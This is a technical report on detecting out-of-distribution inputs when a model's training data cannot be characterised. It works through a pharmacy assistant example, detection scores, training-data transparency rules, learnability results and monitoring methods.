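# Out-of-distribution detection when the training distribution cannot be characterised

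## What out-of-distribution detection is, and why the reference can be missing

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than the one its operators take as the reference. A distribution describes how likely different inputs are, from common to nearly impossible. Inputs from the reference distribution are called in-distribution. Detection matters because most models return an output for anything that fits their input format. A classifier trained on photographs of skin lesions will also produce a diagnosis for a photograph of a carpet, and an OOD detector is meant to stop that diagnosis before anyone reads it.

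Statisticians and engineers have long worked on closely related problems under the names of anomaly, outlier and novelty detection. For deep learning, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, trace the modern form of the task to a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They also state the convention, followed by most of the field, that "in-distribution" refers to the distribution of the training data. This convention suits a small model whose builder has the training set, but it works much less well for an organisation that rents a large language model (a network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) and offers it to the public.

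Suppose a pharmacy runs a question-answering assistant on such a model, and the developer has not disclosed the training data. Four messages arrive. One customer asks in English how many hours to leave between two doses of paracetamol, and another asks the same question in Swahili. A third person wants help with a tax return, and a fourth asks, in fluent and polite English, for help forging a prescription. The pharmacy wants the assistant to answer the first two messages and a filter to stop the other two.

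### Reference, score, threshold, flag

A standard detector compares each new input with a reference, which is usually a set of examples. A score function gives the input a number, and in this report a higher number means the input is further from the reference. The builder picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. How to handle a flagged input, for example by refusing it, sending it to a human reader or logging it, is a separate decision.

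To test a detector, researchers mix in-distribution examples held back from training with examples from another source, and measure how well the detector's score separates the two. Suppose the pharmacy does this with 1,000 old messages it wants answered and 100 it wants flagged.

| Score | Messages that ought to pass | Messages that ought to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 10 |
| Middle | 150 | 30 |
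| High | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

With the threshold between "middle" and "high", the filter flags 50 of the 1,000 acceptable messages, a false positive rate of 5%, and 60 of the 100 unwanted ones, a recall of 60%. The false positive rate is a share of the acceptable messages, not of the flagged ones. Of the 110 flagged messages, 50, or nearly half, are false alarms. If the pharmacy lowers the threshold by one band, recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 20%.

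AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a score without choosing a threshold. If one message is drawn at random from each column, AUROC is the probability that the unwanted message has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An unwanted message in the "high" band outscores the 95% of acceptable messages in the lower bands and ties with the other 5%, which gives a probability of 0.975. The figure is 0.875 for "middle" and 0.4 for "low". Weighted by the counts, the AUROC is 0.6 × 0.975 + 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.89. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but ranks the inputs the wrong way round.

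Papers often also report a figure at a fixed operating point, such as the false positive rate at 95% recall, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If OOD is the positive class, the figure is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD as the negative class, so its "false alarm rate" is the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. For the pharmacy's table, that rate would be 40%.

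### Four basic scores

Many detectors are variations on four scores. In the formulas, x is the input and z is the vector of activations at one of the network's last layers, meaning the numbers that layer computes.

**Maximum softmax probability** applies to a model that sorts inputs into K classes and gives each class y₁ … y_K a probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ p(yᵢ | x)

If the most probable class has a probability of only 0.3, the score is 0.7. Papers usually report the maximum probability itself, where low values are the warning sign, but subtracting it from one makes a higher score mean further away. Computing the score requires only the model and a list of classes, but a chatbot has no such list. For classification tasks, Liu and colleagues instead use the probability that the language model gives to the first token of each class name.

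**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the activations lie from the centre of the reference examples:

s(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average activation vector over the reference examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. An offset of two units from μ adds little to the distance in a direction where the reference examples vary by ten units, but a lot where they vary by a tenth of a unit. When the reference has labelled classes, a common version computes a centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. Computing μ and Σ requires the training data, but the data can be discarded afterwards.

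**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption that the reference forms one tidy cloud:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the activation vector of the k-th closest reference example. It needs the stored activations of the training examples, or of a large sample of them.

**Perplexity** uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of the text itself. The probability of a text of T tokens is the product of the probability of each token given those before it, and perplexity averages this on a logarithmic scale:

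s(x) = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Customers can compute perplexity using only the model, if the developer lets them see token probabilities.

The two distances need reference data, unlike the other two scores, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance detected OOD text much better than maximum softmax probability. They tested the LLaMA language models, by now several generations old, without further training. With newsgroup posts as the reference and other text datasets as OOD, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.997 by Mahalanobis distance and 0.441, slightly worse than guessing, by maximum softmax probability. On a harder test, with some kinds of banking request as the reference and other kinds as OOD, the figures were 0.896 and 0.720. The comparison puts maximum softmax probability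 at some disadvantage, since nobody had yet trained these models to name the classes. The "training data" in these tests was always a modest labelled dataset, and nobody computed a distance to the corpus that LLaMA itself learned from.

Scores based on the probability of a text can rate OOD text as more probable than in-distribution text. Zhang and colleagues took newsgroup posts as in-distribution and sentences from film reviews as OOD, and used the plain probability of the text under Llama 2 as the score. The AUROC was 0.008, meaning that nearly every OOD sentence received a higher probability than nearly every in-distribution post. Length must explain much of this, because each further token makes the product smaller and the review sentences are short. Perplexity removes that effect by averaging over tokens. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Nalisnick and colleagues found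 the same reversal in 2018 with image models, using images that were all the same size. Those models gave photographs of house numbers a higher probability than the kind of pictures they had learned from.

### What changes when an input is "different"

An input can differ from the reference in subject or in form. Semantic shift is a change in subject that calls for a different kind of answer. Covariate shift is a change in form that leaves the right answer the same, such as another language, a regional spelling or a scan in place of typed text. Zhang and colleagues use these shifts to define two levels of difficulty. "Near" OOD inputs show only a semantic shift, while "far" OOD inputs also show a large covariate shift. Liu and colleagues' example of the near case is a question about an account balance, sent to a bank's assistant that handles money transfers. Their example of the far case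 is a question about the first American in space, sent to a system that classifies the sentiment of film reviews.

Far cases are easier to detect, as the figures above suggest, so benchmark results on them can make a detector look better than it is. The pharmacy's Swahili message is a pure covariate shift, because the safe interval between two doses does not depend on the language of the question. The tax message is a semantic shift with hardly any change of form, since it is an ordinary English request for help. The pharmacy wants to accept the change of form and reject the change of subject, but the change of form may well produce the larger score. It also cannot ignore covariate shift entirely, because a model trained on little Swahili may get the dose wrong.

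### Why the training distribution may be impossible to characterise

How common Swahili is in the training data is a matter of fact, but the pharmacy has no way to find out. Four obstacles can prevent it from doing so.

**The developer does not disclose the data.** The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular scoring of AI companies by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM was the great exception, with 95. Some of the fall since 2024 probably comes from stricter marking, since the team rewrote the indicators and made several harder to meet. Training data was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. The "data properties" indicators cover nearly everything someone building a filter would want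 to know: the size of the data, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, access for outsiders, and a description detailed enough for someone else to replicate the data. Companies tend to score poorly on this group, according to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that release their models' weights publicly can still have low overall scores, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) do.

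Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. The European Commission released the form in July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes it as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form's three sections, which cover general information about the provider and model, a list of data sources by type, and a few points on processing, such as the removal of illegal content. It also quotes the Act's statement of purpose, under which a summary should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". The duty began in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models already on the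 market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

Compliance has improved quickly from almost nothing. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. By December, the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had counted 80 in its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 more models that, in its preliminary view, should have a summary but don't. The group's grades for the leading commercial models are mediocre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets C and D+. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets A and A+. The group graded the summaries with copyright holders and other affected people in mind, so a poor grade doesn't necessarily mean a summary is of little use for building a filter.

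The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists gaps in providers' training-data summaries that bear on whether the training distribution can be characterised. Most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and the versions contain different pages. No provider had listed the websites it crawled itself, although the form asks for them. Google used one document for a whole family of differing models. Judging by *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from the published summaries, a completed form gives a size range for each medium, a cut-off date, and a yes or no for each category of source.

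California's own disclosure law, in force since January 2026, has had similar results. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's statement under the law as grouping data across all its systems into public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in court, partly on the ground that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. With such incentives, companies seem unlikely to disclose more voluntarily. Even a better-completed form would help the pharmacy only a little. The pharmacy could usefully learn that the corpus includes Swahili, but it would need examples from the corpus, not just a description, to compute μ, Σ or a nearest neighbour.

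**The data are gone.** A developer may be willing to share the training data but no longer have it. Contracts and privacy rules can require deletion after training, companies close, and the web pages behind a crawl change or disappear. Public datasets can also become unavailable. The AI Accountability Lab mentions Books3, a collection of books that several developers trained on before a copyright complaint took it offline in 2023. The model can remain in use after its data are gone, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. But neither distance score can be computed unless someone saved the activation statistics while the data were available.

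**The corpus is too broad to have a useful boundary.** *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines foundation models by their pre-training on massive and diverse datasets. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat a large language model as an approximation to the distribution of all human language. If that is even roughly right, having the corpus would not help the pharmacy, because each of the four messages would have close neighbours in it. The web contains many tax guides, as well as news reports, court records and crime novels about forged prescriptions. Mahalanobis distance would not help either, because the centre of a collection that contains poetry, source code and tax law lies between the clusters, and an input can be close to it without resembling any text in the collection. Full openness, as with Apertus, removes the obstacle of secrecy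 but does not make the corpus any narrower.

**Developers train a model in stages, each with different data.** They first pre-train it on a broad corpus. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, using far smaller sets of written examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own outputs, graded by a reward. A customer may then fine-tune the model again. Zhang and colleagues observe that building models this way calls for a new look at what "in-distribution" means. The four messages show why. Swahili might be present in the pre-training data but almost absent from the post-training data. Requests to forge documents probably occur in both, and in post-training they occur as examples of what to refuse, so the model can be familiar with a request because its developer wanted it declined.

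Zhang and colleagues score a text by dividing its probability under the pre-trained model by its probability under the fine-tuned one, so a text that fine-tuning made less probable scores high. On the newsgroup test where plain probability got 0.008, this ratio got 1.000. Using the ratio means choosing the fine-tuning data as the reference without further justification, which is sensible when those data describe the job. It also requires token probabilities from both models, but the pharmacy rents one finished model and did no fine-tuning.

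### Unfamiliar, off-task and harmful

Even if none of the four obstacles existed and the pharmacy could measure exactly how familiar each message was, it would not have the filter it wants.

| Message | Unfamiliar to the model | Outside the pharmacy's task | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question in English | No | No | No |
| Dosage question in Swahili | Possibly | No | No |
| Help with a tax return | Very unlikely | Yes | No |
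| Help forging a prescription | Very unlikely | Yes | Yes |

A filter for unfamiliar inputs, if it flags anything, flags the Swahili question, which comes from a customer the pharmacy wants to serve. It passes the tax return and the forgery, which the pharmacy would want stopped. A filter for harm stops the forgery but lets the assistant give tax advice, which could be wrong and would carry the pharmacy's name. Only a filter for the task separates the messages as the pharmacy would, and even that depends on how someone describes the task. A filter that checks whether a message is about prescriptions and medicines would pass the forgery, because the forgery is about them too.

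Familiarity can still be useful. If the model is unreliable in Swahili, the flag could be a good reason to send the question to a pharmacist who reads the language. But even someone who had read the developer's entire corpus would not learn from it what the pharmacy's business is or what it prohibits. The pharmacy has to choose what to compare messages with, whether that is sample questions, a description of the assistant's job or a written policy on what it must not do.

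## Choosing what an input is compared with

A filter cannot recognise OOD messages from the messages alone, so the pharmacy has to choose what to compare them with. One developer might train a model on text in many languages, including Swahili, while another trains a model only on English. The Swahili question about paracetamol is in-distribution for the multilingual model and OOD for the English one. A rule that looks only at the message gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomising does not help, because a rule that flags the message with probability q errs with probability q for the multilingual model and 1 − q for the English one, and these error rates always add up to one.

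The argument applies to every input, because some possible training set contains it and another does not. It applies even to a string of random letters, which is strange only compared with ordinary writing. A model trained on leaked passwords would have learned from thousands of such strings. The argument does not rule out scores computed from the model itself, since training shaped the model.

Even perfect knowledge of the reference distribution is not enough to detect outliers. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a proof by other researchers that no test can reliably beat chance at telling a known distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution. A detector therefore also needs some assumption about what counts as different.

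### Why low density does not define an outlier

The usual idea is that outliers are rare, so a detector should flag inputs where the reference distribution has low density. Density is probability per unit of some scale, and the choice of scale turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose a machine cuts square labels whose side X lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at a side of 0.1 and 1.8 at a side of 0.9, so the small label looks nine times as unusual as the large one. Now describe the same labels by their area, Y = X². For any y between 0 and 1,

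P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ √y) = (√y)² = y

which is the uniform distribution. The two labels have areas of 0.01 and 0.81, and the density is 1 at both. Squaring squeezes the short sides into a narrow range of areas and stretches the long ones over a wide range. The density at each point gets divided by the local stretch, which is 2x, and 2x / 2x = 1. The labels are the same as before, but the outlier has gone.

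Le Lan and Dinh prove more general versions of this. Under weak assumptions, some reversible change of description makes a continuous distribution uniform, in any number of dimensions. Another gives every input any chosen density, so it can completely reverse the ranking. In two or more dimensions, a reversible change can also swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. These results hold even when the distribution is known exactly, so neither more data nor a better model would help.

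Density can also mislead without an artificial change of description. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all shades of black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. Anyone would call the white pixels the outliers, but they fill a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the black pixels do, so the two groups have the same density. A density-based detector instead flags one particular dark grey, which is hard to tell from black by eye.

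Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the proofs do not apply directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens and has probabilities instead of densities, but they point to a similar problem in deciding which inputs count as the same. The paracetamol question has hundreds of possible wordings, and its probability is spread over all of them, so each wording may be less probable than a stock sentence about something much rarer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth of the probability it gives a typical cat, a difference that is no use for detecting other animals.

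One remedy is to divide two densities:

s(x) = p_background(x) / p_reference(x)

The background is a guess at where the unwanted inputs come from. If the background for the labels makes all side lengths equally likely, the score measured by side is 1/(2x), which is 5 for the small label and about 0.56 for the large one. Measuring by area instead divides both densities by the same 2x, which cancels, so the scores do not change. The ratio of pre-trained to fine-tuned probability that Zhang and colleagues used has this form, with the pre-trained model as background. This approach requires a second reference, and a poor guess at the background makes the score less reliable.

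Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show that a poor model of the reference data can detect outliers better than an exact one. In-distribution values centre on 0 and OOD values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores by the exact in-distribution density has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags values near −2, where almost no OOD inputs fall. Detection works best with a bell curve centred infinitely far to the left, which describes the data very badly but always treats larger values as more suspicious. This raises the AUROC to about 0.92, but choosing that model requires knowing that the OOD inputs lie to the right.

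### What acceptable examples alone can teach a detector

The pharmacy may have thousands of old messages it was happy to answer and no examples of what it will want to stop. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from such data. They consider a set of candidate rules and a family of possible situations, where each situation has an in-distribution and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error converges to that of the best candidate rule as the number of in-distribution examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

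If the family includes every possible situation and the candidate rules differ at all in what they flag, detection is not learnable, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap. For example, "Can you fill in this prescription form for me?" might come from a confused customer or a forger. The best verdict depends on how often each sends it, and the old messages contain no information about forgers.

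Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD data have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both. Their result rests on three assumptions: every input has at least one candidate rule that flags it, the set of rules has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a set of rules can fit), and there is no cap on how many different inputs a rule may accept. Finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, so the lack of OOD examples makes detection harder here. In a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

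Fang and colleagues also have positive results. If the inputs lie in a bounded region and the reference must be one of finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, some candidate rule comes close to the best possible both at accepting it and at flagging every OOD distribution that the family pairs with it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

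Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. In their "non-uniform" version, the number of examples an algorithm needs may depend on the distribution it meets, so it need not be known in advance. Disjoint supports are still not enough, even with no restriction on the rules, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many situations, with OOD inputs anywhere between the examples. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation. When one input in ten is OOD, that bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a filter that accepts everything.

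If the two supports lie at least some known distance τ apart, the detector can accept every input within τ of an example, which is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Under this assumption, the detector never accepts an OOD input, and the accepted region grows to cover the reference as examples accumulate. If the builder also knows a limit on how widely the reference spreads, Garov and Chaudhuri can bound in advance how many examples are needed. A known limit on how abruptly the density of either distribution can change has much the same effect as a gap.

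In these cases the builder supplies a fact that is not in the examples, such as the width of the gap. The pharmacy does not know a τ for its messages, and a request to explain a prescription may differ by only a few words from a request to forge one. Its filter could still work, because the theorems concern guarantees over whole families of situations and the pharmacy faces only one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That seems plausible, but it gives the pharmacy no way to check whether its messages have those properties.

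### Classifiers and the question they were trained to answer

Li and colleagues raise the more practical objection that many detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose. Distance scores measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training examples. Scores such as maximum softmax probability measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that the resulting errors have no simple fix.

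The plainest example from Li and colleagues is an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which sorts new pictures of these classes with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the in-distribution pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because the network had been trained to separate cats from vehicles and grouped anything with fur and four legs with the cats.

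To find out whether a better distance could help, the researchers ran an oracle experiment. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier on their activations for in-distribution and OOD images, with labels saying which was which. No real detector has those labels. On the harder OOD sets, even this oracle could not separate new images cleanly, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little strong, because a more flexible method might find differences that a linear classifier misses.

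In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied activations of which some contain the relevant difference but many don't. They reduced the activations to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and kept the number that gave the best AUROC against a particular OOD set. Detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the components again required the OOD images, and the choice did not transfer to other OOD sets. For one model, the components that most improved detection of one OOD set worsened detection of plant and animal photographs and of surface textures. With only acceptable images, there is no basis for choosing which directions to weight heavily.

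Scores based on uncertainty both flag in-distribution inputs and miss OOD ones. An ImageNet classifier may split its probability between two correct labels for a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a cup on it, although the photograph is ordinary for the dataset. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images.

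Li and colleagues also examine the usual fixes. Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters becomes less useful as training data grow, because that uncertainty shrinks even though OOD inputs still exist. Adding an "anything else" class helps only with inputs that resemble the examples in that class. When they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", it rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

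Larger models do better, which weakens the argument somewhat. On their hardest image test, the maximum-logit score, a close relative of maximum softmax probability, missed 80% of OOD images with ResNet-50, an older network. It missed 45% with DINOv2, a much larger network pre-trained on images from the internet. That is still far too many for a safety filter, but because the flaw shrinks with scale, it may matter less in the models people now use.

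The dog problem probably applies least to language models. A network trained to predict text on every subject should represent the difference between dogs and cats, or between medicines and taxes, because the next word depends on it. The high AUROCs that Liu and colleagues found for Mahalanobis distance with LLaMA are consistent with this. The problem of irrelevant directions should apply in full, because a language model's activations encode subject, language, tone, length and much else, and the reference examples alone are not enough to determine which of these matter to the pharmacy. The confusion of uncertainty with unfamiliarity also applies, but in a different form. "Suggest a name for my cat" is an everyday request with thousands of good answers, so a model's prediction of the next word may be very uncertain even though the request is familiar.

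There is little direct evidence on language. Li and colleagues tested one text model, BART, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Score thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because those pairs call for the same three labels as the training data, so a model that stays confident on them may be doing what its owner wants. Their criticism of density models is also based on image models, though it should apply to language models, which assign probabilities to text in the same sense.

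Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a change in the input should trigger an alarm or whether the model should handle it. They found that one popular way of training a network to be unsure about outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%, so the two aims can conflict.

### The older parallel in network security

Security engineers faced the same choice decades ago. A signature-based intrusion detection system compares network traffic with descriptions of known attacks. An anomaly-based system compares it with a profile of normal traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic departs from that profile. The main appeal of anomaly detection was that it could catch attacks nobody had described yet, which signatures miss.

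In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why operators made so little use of anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things it has not. The "closed world" is the assumption that everything outside the known examples belongs to the opposite class. Normal network traffic is too varied for that assumption to hold. A new backup schedule or a sudden burst of visitors can look highly abnormal and be harmless, while an intruder with a stolen password may look like any other employee. An alarm that indicates only unusual activity leaves the operator to work out whether anything is wrong. Sommer and Paxson recommended building detectors for a narrow, well-understood class of attacks instead.

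The pharmacy's Swahili question is like the backup, and the polite request for a forgery is like the stolen password. A written list of forbidden requests is like a set of signatures, and is also weak against anything its author did not think of.

### Four questions a filter can answer

Robotics adds the question of whether the model will cope with the input, which neither kind of intrusion detector addresses. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, note that an unusual camera image may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure. In their tests on a simulated robot, a black rectangle over part of the image cut successful runs from 57 to 17 in 100. With a shift in colour, the robot had no failures in 100 runs, which is odd because it failed 43 times with unaltered images.

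Mahato and Ren used labelled failures as the reference for their monitor, training a linear classifier on the robot's activations to detect the moments shortly before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 with the rectangle, though the test runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs. When the camera image jittered instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A record of past failures is therefore a usable reference, but a monitor built on it may not detect failures with a new cause.

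For the pharmacy, the equivalent is a set of questions, some in Swahili, whose answers a pharmacist has checked. Unwanted compliance must count as a failure along with wrong answers, because the right response to the forger is a refusal. The table gives the reference each question needs and the result a well-made filter for that question would give.

| Question | Reference needed | Dosage, English | Dosage, Swahili | Tax return | Forged prescription |
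|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unfamiliar? | Training data, or traces of it in the model | Pass | Flag if Swahili was rare in training | Pass | Pass |
| Is it off-task? | Sample messages or a written description of the job | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag, if the reference covers purpose as well as subject |
| Will the model fail on it? | Checked answers to similar messages | Pass, if checks go well | Flag if checks find wrong doses | Flag if checks find bad tax advice | Flag if checks find that the model complies |
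| Is it forbidden? | A written policy | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the policy excludes tax advice | Flag |

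## Reading familiarity from the model alone

Training leaves traces in a model that an operator can look for even without the training data. How much the operator can find depends on their access to the model. An ordinary chatbot service returns only text. Some services also return token probabilities, and *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this grey-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect its weights and activations.

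### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a text from left to right. It depends partly on how much similar text the model learned from, and partly on how predictable the text would be to anyone. "My order number is 7Q4KX92B" is an everyday message for a pharmacy. But if the code is random and the model reads it one character at a time, even a perfect model of pharmacy messages would give each character a probability of about 1/36, so the code would have a perplexity of about 36.

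Strange text can also have a low perplexity. Suppose a broken web form sends a garbled line of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000. The perplexity is 1,000. If the form sends the line ten times over, the model can copy the later lines from the first, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 per token. The perplexity of the whole message is then

exp[ (10 × ln 1,000 − 90 × ln 0.9) / 100 ] ≈ 2.2

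which is far below that of the order number.

Averaging also hides short unusual passages in long messages. If a letter has 300 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, adding ten tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each raises its perplexity only from 20 to about 24. The pharmacy could instead score each message by its least probable short stretch, but then it would flag every order number.

Comparisons of perplexity between languages are especially unreliable. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually splits Swahili words into more pieces than English ones, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess from the earlier ones. A Swahili sentence can therefore have a modest perplexity per token under a model that knows little Swahili. Post-training mostly trains the model on its replies, not on predicting what users write, so the perplexity of a customer's message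 may also be a poor measure of how well post-training covered such messages.

For the pharmacy, perplexity mainly catches garbled text, so it is more useful as part of a combined filter than alone. The three English messages are all ordinary prose, and there is no reason to expect the forged prescription to have higher perplexity than the dosage question. The ratio Zhang and colleagues used cancels much of the general predictability, but computing it requires a fine-tuned copy of the model.

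### Disagreement among sampled answers

Another signal needs only text. The operator sends the same message to the model several times, with random sampling switched on, and checks whether the answers agree. Different wordings of one answer should count as agreement, so a second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed as a way to detect made-up answers, is the entropy of these groups:

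s(x) = −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀

where p꜀ is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose the pharmacy samples ten answers to the English dosage question. Nine say four hours, in nine different wordings, and one says two hours. The score is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. For the Swahili question, four answers say four hours, three say six and three say eight, which gives a score of about 1.09. With ten answers, scores can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all have different meanings. Without the grouping by meaning, the English question would also score 2.30, because no two answers have the same wording.

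Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its answer, so it is more relevant to predicting whether the model will fail than to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ten sampled answers to a familiar request, such as suggesting a name for a cat, may all differ and produce the maximum score. If an unfamiliar input such as a string of random letters leads to ten requests to rephrase, the score is 0 because the responses all have the same meaning.

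Agreement does not show that an answer is right, either. If the model has learned a wrong Swahili word for a number, all ten answers may give the same wrong interval. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes overconfidence on OOD inputs to the usual training objective, which minimises errors only on in-distribution data. Semantic entropy doesn't help much with the forger either, because ten refusals would agree with each other, and so would ten sets of the same instructions.

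The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one, and grouping them can take up to 45 comparisons. That may be worthwhile for a question about a medicine, but probably not for every message.

### Rebuilding training images from stored averages

An operator with access to the weights can sometimes recover averages over the training data. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer during training and keeps their running mean and variance. These statistics remain in the model after the images are gone. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to generate substitute training images. Its method, C2IR, has three steps.

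1. Start with an image x̂ of random noise and a class c, such as "bird". Adjust the pixels to minimise

   −log p(c | x̂) + Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − vₗ‖

   where mₗ and vₗ are the stored mean and variance at layer l, and μₗ and σ²ₗ are the same quantities for the new image. The first term makes the classifier recognise a bird. The other two make the activations resemble those of the training images.

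2. Repeat this until each class has 2,500 synthetic images, and record their average activation āₗ,꜀ at every layer. The average gives more weight to the parts of a layer that most affect the score for that class.

3. For a new image x, take the class c that the classifier considers most probable and compute

   s(x) = Σₗ αₗ,꜀ |aₗ(x) − āₗ,꜀|

   where aₗ(x) is the image's own average activation at layer l. The weight αₗ,꜀ is larger for layers to which the class score was more sensitive while the noise was turning into a picture.

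Chen and colleagues tested C2IR on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. C2IR's AUROC averaged 0.975 over seven OOD datasets, compared with 0.937 for maximum softmax probability. It was 0.988 on photographs of house numbers and lowest, at 0.911, on CIFAR-100, which contains similar pictures of other things. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, C2IR also accepted 41% of CIFAR-100 images.

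On three of the OOD datasets, C2IR had an average AUROC of 0.989, close to the 0.994 of a Mahalanobis detector that used real in-distribution and OOD images. But the synthetic images are not a general replacement for the lost ones. When Chen and colleagues gave them to three other detectors designed to learn from real training images, the averages were 0.461, 0.654 and 0.871. C2IR probably does better because it uses only layer averages, which the synthesis was set up to match.

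The method can recover only information the classifier retained. Li and colleagues' classifier grouped dogs with cats, and synthetic images of cats would not restore the difference. The method also needs a list of classes and stored batch statistics. Language models generally have neither. Their normalisation rescales each token's activations separately and stores no averages over the training data. The pharmacy could use C2IR on a classifier that recognises photographs of pills, but not on its assistant.

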